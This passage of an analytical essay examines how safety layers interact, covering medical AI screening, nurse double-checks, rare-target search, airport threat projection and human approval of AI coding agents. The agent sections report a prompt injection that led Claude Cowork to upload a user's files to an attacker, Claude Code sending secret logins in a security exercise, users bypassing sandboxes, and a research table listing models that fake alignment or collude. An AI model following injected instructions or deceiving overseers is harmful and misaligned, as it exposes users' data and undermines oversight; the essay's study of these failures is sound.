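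Later studies have not repeated the finding. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate after AI was significantly different from its rate before.

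The two studies may not contradict each other. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Polish study, suggested that any loss might disappear after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also counted only growths of 5 millimetres or more. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas after AI was introduced as before, so any loss in Poland may have been among small growths that the Norwegian measure leaves out. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a growth to 12% higher.

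A Japanese study came closer to the Polish arrangement. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not fall, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. A letter in reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), noted that in the same data doctors had found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and suggested that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The researchers matched the two groups of patients but did not assign them at random, so patients with cancer may have ended up in the rooms without AI for some other reason.

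In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, although trainees might be expected to suffer most from learning with it. The study included only six doctors, so this is weak evidence. The case that AI makes doctors worse at unaided colonoscopy rests largely on one observational study, whose patients changed at a time that makes its result hard to interpret.

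### A Swedish trial of the whole

MASAI, a trial of AI-supported breast screening in Sweden, points to a much better result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to usual screening or AI-supported screening. In usual screening, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms without AI. In AI-supported screening, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists in this group also saw the software's marks.

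Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the usual arrangement, and had 44% less to read, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which include cancers that screening had not found. These "interval cancers" are found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the results met that standard. They did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, since the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. Both arrangements correctly cleared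 98.5% of women without cancer.

Gommers and colleagues also reported that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. The total here is cancers found at screening plus interval cancers, so the percentage rises when doctors find more cancers at screening, even if the number of interval cancers hardly changes. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next round of screening. Finding them early may still have done a lot of good, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the position paper treats as a sign of real benefit. But interval cancers are the better guide to what got past the layers, and by that measure the two arrangements were about equal, although AI-supported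 screening took far less work from radiologists.

### Better overall, worse in places

MASAI could have succeeded even if doctors became much worse at finding the cancers that the software misses. Suppose that the software marks 900 of 1,000 cancers. Doctors working alone miss 20% of those 900 and 50% of the other 100, or 230 in all. With the software, they miss only 10% of the 900, because the marks draw their attention to the right places, but 80% of the other 100. They now miss 170 in all, 60 fewer than before, even though they miss 30 more of the cancers that the software doesn't mark.

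Looking longer at the areas the software marks may produce both changes. RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, describes an eye-tracking study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women. With AI, they were more accurate and spent longer looking at areas that contained real lesions. Spending time on a marked area helps when the mark is right, but it may leave less time for the rest of the image.

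A health service deciding whether to adopt AI-supported screening mostly needs a trial like MASAI, which counts missed cancers among ordinary women and captures any effect, good or bad, that the software has on radiologists. Taib's experiment could not replace such a trial because the researchers chose cases so that the AI would miss 14 of 40 cancers. The fall from 71% to 39% is therefore a very poor estimate of AI's effect on screening.

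But the results of a trial of doctors and software together apply only to the software, doctors and patients it included. In the example above, suppose that a clinic buys a new scanner and the software begins to miss 300 of the 1,000 cancers instead of 100. If the doctors' habits stay the same, they miss 310 with the software, while doctors working alone would miss 290. With these figures, the pairing does harm once the software misses more than a quarter of cancers. To work this out, a clinic would need the doctors' separate miss rates for marked and unmarked cancers, not just the trial's total. An experiment like Taib's can supply those rates. For days when the software is down, the clinic would also need a figure like the one Budzyń and colleagues tried to measure.

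The totals from MASAI do not show these rates separately. In Norwegian data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. If the figures were similar in Sweden, about one in eight of the cancers that ordinary screening catches would have gone to a single radiologist with a reassuring score. Researchers could measure the score's effect by showing such images to some radiologists with the score and to others without it.

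Screening programmes can also prevent radiologists from treating an image as clear because the software hasn't marked it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. Examinations with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had picked them out, so the AI could still add a suspicion. However, the radiologists knew that the AI would check the images after them, and might have searched less carefully as a result.

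Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people do this. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography study in which doctors detected less when they expected help from AI. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested searches for rare cancers and found that people missed fewer in total when they searched before seeing the software's marks than when they saw the marks from the start. Searching first did lead them to miss more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, 11% instead of 6%.

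## Double-checking drugs and searching for rare targets

One person's check can weaken another's even when no software is involved. In many children's hospitals, two nurses check a drug before a child receives it, but the second nurse often hears the first nurse's answer before looking. People who search for dangerous items have a different problem. They miss a larger share of these items when they seldom find any, and a good earlier layer leaves few to find.

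### Two nurses and one answer

In an independent double-check, each nurse checks the dose separately, without telling the other what to expect. In a primed check, one nurse first tells the other what to expect, perhaps by holding up a syringe and saying, "Five milligrams of morphine." The second nurse may then see what the first one said, even if it is wrong. The Macondo crew were in a similar position when they read the pressure test after hearing that the cement was good.

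In a study published in *BMJ Quality and Safety*, Westbrook and colleagues measured how often nurses do independent and primed double-checks. In 2016 their observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney, who gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The hospital required independent double-checks for most drugs and had a detailed policy, with a flow chart, on how to do them. Of the 3,563 doses that needed such a check, only 36 got one. Another 3,296 got a primed check, and 231 got an incomplete check or none. A manager who counted completed double-checks, but not how nurses did them, would have seen compliance above 90%.

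The researchers then compared each dose with the patient's chart. They found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others. They counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital rules as an error, but about one dose in nine had errors that could have caused moderate or serious harm. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check. Plausible values ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Nurses may also have skipped the check on doses that looked simple, which would make double-checking seem less useful than it was.

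Priming can't be the whole explanation. The second check was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do it for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses, although only seven of the checks were independent. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for an optional check, and Westbrook and colleagues suggest that nurses ask when a check is likely to matter. A colleague may also pay more attention to a nurse who is unsure about a calculation than to one who needs a routine sign-off.

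They suggest several other reasons why compulsory checks might do little. Two people may share the responsibility so that neither fully takes it, a junior nurse may defer to a senior one, and a check that staff repeat all day can become a ritual. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. Shared responsibility would make the first nurse less careful as well as the second, much as Sagan feared with guards. The Sydney study could not detect this, because it did not also observe the same nurses under a rule that made them solely responsible.

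A second nurse did seem to help in a randomised simulation that Westbrook and colleagues describe, in which researchers planted errors and assigned 43 pairs of nurses to double-check or single-check. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs caught the errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. Most pairs in both groups missed the errors, and with so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance. In some double-checking pairs, the second nurse made things worse by rushing the first nurse or wrongly reassuring one who had voiced concerns. The trial compared a second check with none, so it does not show that any benefit came from the second check being independent.

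Better evidence is scarce. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies of varying quality. Only three were randomised, and one of those was a simulation. The main support for independent checks is therefore the sensible argument that two people are less likely to make the same mistake if neither knows the other's answer.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. This may be hard to do for every dose. Even the mostly primed checks in Sydney took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes each, which added up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

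Some hospitals therefore double-check fewer drugs. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs detected errors better than units that double-checked everything. A cancer centre in Singapore made double-checking optional after staff came to treat it as a "ritualistic chant", and reported errors fell from between six and eight a year to four. But incident reports include only errors that somebody notices, so the number may have fallen partly because fewer second checkers were there to notice them.

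### Targets that seldom appear

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the test with tools hidden among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Volunteers missed 10% of the tools when half the images had one, 19% when one in 10 did, and 31% when one in 50 did.

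Fleck and Mitroff thought that many of these people had seen the tool but pressed "absent" too quickly, out of habit. They gave a second group of ten volunteers a key for correcting the previous answer. At the lowest frequency, this group missed 27% before corrections and 10% after them. However, slowing people down doesn't always help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite an experiment in which a forced delay before answering did not remove the effect.

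Researchers have mostly debated two other explanations. People may want more evidence before they call something a target, or they may give up searching sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but they were no worse on average at telling targets from other things. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so weaker results may have gone unpublished and the average shift may be too high.

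The same shift can run in reverse when targets are common. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment on simulated baggage in which 98% of the images contained a target. People raised more false alarms but did not answer "present" any faster, so haste alone cannot explain the change.

These results come from people's answers, which don't show whether they looked at the targets they missed. Eye-tracking studies suggest that both explanations are partly right. According to *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), people often fail to look at a rare target at all, and are also more likely to dismiss it when they do look.

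Dewis and colleagues proposed that mind wandering also contributes to missing rare targets. They had 60 people search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and after one in four searches asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for much of the increase in misses when targets were rare, though they did not conclude that it was the only cause. People who have just found a target may be more inclined to report that they were concentrating, which would exaggerate the link. On images without a target, which made up 90% of those shown to the rare-target group, rarity had no clear effect on mind wandering.

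When a filter makes targets rare, it affects the searcher's behaviour even if the searcher does not trust the filter or know that it exists, as with the hidden decay that Rasmussen described. Telling people not to trust the filter would therefore do little about this behavioural coupling. Fleck and Mitroff even warned their volunteers that targets would be rare and that they should resist answering "absent" automatically.

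Feedback seems to matter more. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every image whether they were right, because the feedback kept confirming that there was usually nothing to find. People seldom get such prompt feedback in ordinary jobs, so laboratory results may overstate how much their behavior shifts at work. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found that misses tripled.

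### Professional searchers

Training and experience don't appear to remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists or airport security officers). *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. To compare miss rates, the researchers later had six radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the women had cancer.

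In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe roughly estimates that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. A test session differs from clinical work in more than the number of cancers, because radiologists know that it is a test and that no patient depends on the answer. Fleck and Mitroff cite an earlier laboratory study of radiologists that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. They also point out that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while airport screeners spend 3 to 5 seconds on a bag and have less chance to catch a hasty answer.

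### A better filter and a worse checker

Fleck and Mitroff's miss rates can show how improving a filter affects the checker behind it. Suppose that 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless cases arrive, that the filter stops only dangerous ones, and that the dangerous cases it misses are no harder to detect than the ones it stops.

| Filter | Dangerous cases left for the checker | Their share of what the checker sees | Checker's miss rate | Cases that get past both | Multiplication predicts |
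|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50% | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Misses 11% | about 110 | 10% | 19% | 21 | 11 |
| Misses 2% | 20 | 2% | 31% | 6 | 2 |

Each improvement to the filter still makes the whole system safer. But although the better filter lets through less than a fifth as many dangerous cases as the worse one, the number that get past both layers falls only to about 30% of what it was. Many laboratory tests use a set in which half the cases are dangerous. Anyone who tests the checker this way will get the 10% figure and predict only a third of the number that actually get past both layers.

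A better filter would do harm only if the checker's miss rate rose faster than the number of dangerous cases fell. Wolfe's 2005 experiment was far from that point, since targets became 50 times rarer and the miss rate rose only about fourfold. But in an airport security game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players missed 8% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If rarity alone caused that gap, making targets seven times rarer might achieve almost nothing. However, the rare and common items were different, and some of the rare ones may have been harder to see.

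As in the earlier example of the switched-off filter, a sudden filter failure could leave the system less safe than if it had never had one. A checker used to finding one dangerous case in 50 might at first miss 31% of all 1,000. Checkers should miss a smaller share as they start finding more, but nobody knows how many cases would get through before then.

### Planting false threats

Airports try to keep screeners alert by making threats seem less rare. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that the threat was not real. Managers can track each screener's score, and in the United States a screener who falls below the standard for a month has to take more training. Many countries require the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz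 à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

Laboratory evidence gives some support to the idea. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was adding short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms, which would mean more bags for airport staff to open.

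Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the work instead, which is closer to what airports do. In one experiment this raised the share of real targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms. The gain depended heavily on which targets they planted. When people had to look for both a T and an O and every planted target was a T, they found no more of the real O's than before. Eye tracking in a similar experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen more often. So planting guns might do little to help screeners find an unusual bomb, though Becker and colleagues think that planting varied weapons might help people find weapons in general.

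Evidence from real workplaces is more limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the system had higher detection rates than airports that had not, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Performance data are also classified, so outside researchers have difficulty judging how well the system works. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some inserted images look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. A screener who learns to recognise the fakes by their flaws could score highly without getting better at finding weapons.

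The results are less encouraging for breast screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. But two readers are a demanding comparison, so inserting known cases might still help someone who reads alone.

In the example above, the checker behind the better filter sees 20 dangerous cases and 1,000 harmless ones. Adding about 91 planted cases would raise the share of dangerous-looking ones to 10%. If the checker's miss rate then fell from 31% to 19%, about four real cases would get through instead of six, and the checker would have 9% more cases to review. This assumes that the planted cases resemble the real ones closely enough for the checker to catch more of the real ones too.

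Planted threats would be useful even if they did not make anyone more alert. An organisation rarely knows how many real threats its screeners miss, but because it knows how many it planted, it can measure a miss rate during ordinary work. It cannot get this rate from accident reports. To estimate the conditional miss rate of a checker who works behind a filter, the organisation should plant cases of the kind that the filter lets through, since easy cases would make the estimate too low. The estimate also applies only while the planting continues, because the planted cases help keep the checker looking.

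## People who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents stop before a risky action and ask the user for permission. Like an airport screener, the user has to notice an occasional bad request in a long run of harmless ones. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, have published figures on how people handle these requests. Both companies now offer software that answers most of the requests for the user.

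### Four layers around an agent

| Layer | What it does | How it can change the user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model less likely to attempt something harmful | Long runs without trouble give the user less reason to check |
| Permission prompt | Holds a risky action until the user approves it | Many requests leave little time for each |
| Sandbox | Limits which files and networks the agent can reach | Fewer prompts, and less at stake inside the sandbox |
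| Classifier | A monitor that judges proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones | Hardly any prompts, so the user mostly watches or reviews afterwards |

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About 32% of survey respondents said they oversee an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. Three interviewees paid less attention to permission requests when the agent was working in a sandbox or other controlled environment.

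This is behavioural coupling, but it may be sensible, since an agent that cannot reach anything valuable needs less watching. The risk is that users expect more from a sandbox than it provides. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. An outside report showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox enforced its rules correctly, but they did not cover this kind of upload.

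### What approval rates leave out

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change, shell command and network connection. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic first reported that users approved about 93% of prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were clicking by reflex.

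A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are tired. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. The classifier that OpenAI uses for Codex cannot get tired, yet it approves about 99% of the requests it reviews, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do scrutinise some things. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and they seldom have that kind of reason to refuse a request to run a routine test. Differences in what people are judging may therefore explain as much of the gap between 39% and 3% as differences in how carefully they judge.

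Users' own reports are more direct evidence of fatigue. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and about a fifth approved them by default. Yet 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Some respondents may have saved their attention for the requests that matter, which would raise the approval rate without making them worse at stopping dangerous actions.

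### Ways round the prompt

OpenAI describes the sandbox and the approval prompt in Codex as two layers that work together, but some users weaken the sandbox to avoid the prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Since a Python program can do almost anything, this rule leaves a very large hole. Other users switch to a mode with no sandbox. These users were annoyed by the prompts, and that was reason enough to weaken the sandbox even if they didn't trust another layer too much.

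Claude Code's users have done much the same. By June 2026, almost half of its active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Like accident reports, these cases cannot show how often automatic approval ends badly.

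A sandbox can reduce annoyance by making fewer prompts necessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced one for Claude Code, and the company later reported 84% fewer prompts. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, the sandbox contained 9,280 and left 720 for review. OpenAI's classifier approved 713 of those and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

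If those seven actions were the only dangerous ones, the sandbox raised the share of dangerous actions among those the reviewer saw from 0.07% to about 1%. People miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common, so removing harmless requests might make a human reviewer more accurate.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to argue that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. If it asks the user to approve 50 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, the user might catch four of those eight. If it asks about all 1,000, the exhausted user might catch only one of the 10. The paper did not test its model on people, so the best number of approval requests remains unknown.

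### Approving less and interrupting more

People may check agents' actions less because they have switched to other methods of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers also control agents by setting limits in advance, planning the work with them, watching them run and reviewing the results. Someone who does these things well may not need to approve each step.

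Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some support for this. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concluded that experienced users were probably still monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

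But interruptions would rise even if people watched no more closely, because a user who has turned prompts off can no longer correct the agent by refusing a request and can only interrupt it. Suppose each turn has five prompts and a new user refuses 3% of them. In 100 turns, this user refuses 15 requests and interrupts five times, stepping in 20 times. An experienced user who has no prompts and interrupts nine times steps in less than half as often.

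The most common reason for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The second, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. None of the five leading reasons was that Claude was about to do something dangerous, though those five cover only about two-thirds of interruptions. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. From the start, the people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from those who give up after ten.

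Interrupting works only if people notice a problem. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. For example, a hidden note in a résumé biased one agent's advice on choosing between job applicants. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. The researchers designed the attacks to be stealthy and avoided leading participants to expect a security test, so people might do better at spotting an agent's clumsier mistakes.

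*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that in 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs when they supervised an agent operating the website, largely because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. They also concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

Users also have to interrupt an agent in time. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. Users can still repair the damage from most of the others, even if they notice it late. But someone watching an agent can't stop an irreversible action that takes a fraction of a second, so it has to be checked beforehand.

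### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic has measured how often people miss a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. The company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

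The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. Fatigue explains only a small part of the misses, however, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

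The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about what a command could damage. Anthropic also published the experiment to justify making its classifier the default. These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary users miss exactly 86%, but the true rate would have to be much lower for the prompts to count as a strong layer.

The published totals also reveal how the testers did on the commands that the classifier missed:

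| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, testers refused only six. They therefore missed about 95% of these commands, compared with 86% of all the commands. If the testers' failures had been independent of the classifier's, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The testers were not relying on the classifier, so the difference suggests a shared blind spot. Having these testers check the commands the classifier allowed would have stopped very few more.

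For reviewers this inattentive, adding the classifier is an improvement even if they then stop reviewing altogether. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, in which the classifier missed 17%. A careful reviewer who misses only 5% of such actions would therefore do worse by leaving everything to the classifier. If they kept reviewing what it allowed, the two together would miss fewer than the reviewer had alone, as long as the reviewer missed less than 29% of the unwanted actions it let through. Anthropic conceded that for people who carefully approve every action, its classifier was "arguably a regression".

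The classifier also depends on the user, because it has to decide whether the user authorised an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action. A careless approval can therefore make the classifier more likely to allow a dangerous action later. In an internal security exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending secret login details to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes could not catch this, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have helped.

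### When the prompt hides the danger

Some users approve dangerous requests because the approval prompt does not show what is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so even an attentive user might approve the request.

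In one experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 32.5% when they could also see the exact command, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, and to 24.2% when the display linked those steps to their combined effect. The drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance. The fuller displays took about twice as long to read, and volunteers with only 12 requests had little time to get tired. In daily use, people might soon stop reading the extra information.

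The design of the other layers may also affect what people approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through the same simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action agreed to 40% of those seven requests. When a model had first let through eight harmless actions, people agreed to 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They mostly chose to have the agent ask for approval, and then agreed to 67% of the requests it made.

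The people with rules stopped only about 40% of the unwanted actions, including those their rules blocked automatically, while those who reviewed every action individually stopped 60%. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan could not establish the reason. Yan also added people to the group with rules after the random assignment had ended. Some of the approvals were harmless, since one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

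### What would tell decay from watching

None of these studies compares the total number of dangerous actions that new and experienced users stop, whether at a prompt or by interrupting the agent. Anthropic's testers faced prompts but could not show whether they would have caught the problem by watching, and its usage data include the number of interruptions but not the danger they prevented.

To test whether experience has dulled people or they have sensibly changed their method, a company could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in the real projects of users who had agreed to take part. It would randomly assign both new and experienced users either to approve each step or to let the agent run, then count how many imitations each group stopped before a real action would have done lasting damage. If experience has dulled people, experienced users should stop fewer than new users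 under both arrangements. If they have sensibly changed their method, experienced users who let the agent run should stop at least as many as new users who approve each step. Based on Anthropic's figures for testers early in a session, those new users could stop as few as one in six.

The same method could test how users respond to the permission prompts that remain. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user may not have read a permission prompt for weeks, and the agent has just repeatedly attempted actions the classifier judged dangerous. A miss rate measured on ordinary prompts, most of them harmless, would be a poor guide to how people respond to these.

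## AI safeguards that share blind spots or change one another

An AI system can have several automated safety layers, such as safety training, a monitor and a second model that reviews the finished work. These layers do not get tired of approving requests, but their failures can still be linked. Developers often build several layers from similar models, which may miss the same cases, and one layer can change how another performs.

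### From 27 programs to seven techniques

Software engineers found shared blind spots long before language models existed. In the experiment mentioned earlier, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million test cases. Most versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if the versions had failed independently.

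Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether methods for making AI models safe tend to fail together. If ten methods each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail one time in ten billion. If they always failed together, all ten would fail 10% of the time, as often as a single method.

Even a rare shared weakness can make safeguards fail together far more often than multiplying their individual failure rates predicts. Suppose ten methods each fail 10% of the time, but one condition, present 1% of the time, defeats all ten. They will then fail together at least 1% of the time, which is at least a hundred million times the predicted rate. An eleventh method would hardly help unless it worked under that condition.

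Dung and Mai examined seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a person picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty, and alter them.
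- **Scientist AI:** developers build a model that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined result.

They then judged which techniques might fail under each of seven conditions:

| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost in money or performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
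| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models begin pretending to share human goals early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Models collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
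| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

This leaves out three combinations that Dung and Mai marked as unclear. In their text, they also treat deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification, although their table does not.

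Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven conditions. They are also the easiest to adopt because all three fit the way companies already train models, and Dung and Mai think they share so many weaknesses because they rely on this common method. A company that adds whichever layer is easiest to add will therefore tend to choose one that resembles those it already has. Debate and representation engineering overlap only in the last row, so they look like a better pair, but nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or combines well with ordinary training.

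The table contains no failure rates, only judgements that Dung and Mai called exploratory. Two techniques in the same row might still fail in different cases. The first row is unlike the others, since an unaffordable technique fails because nobody uses it. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety testing, so the table cannot show whether a monitor would catch what training misses.

### Models that make the same mistakes

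Developers typically use one frontier language model to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research organisation. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the monitor will miss many of them.

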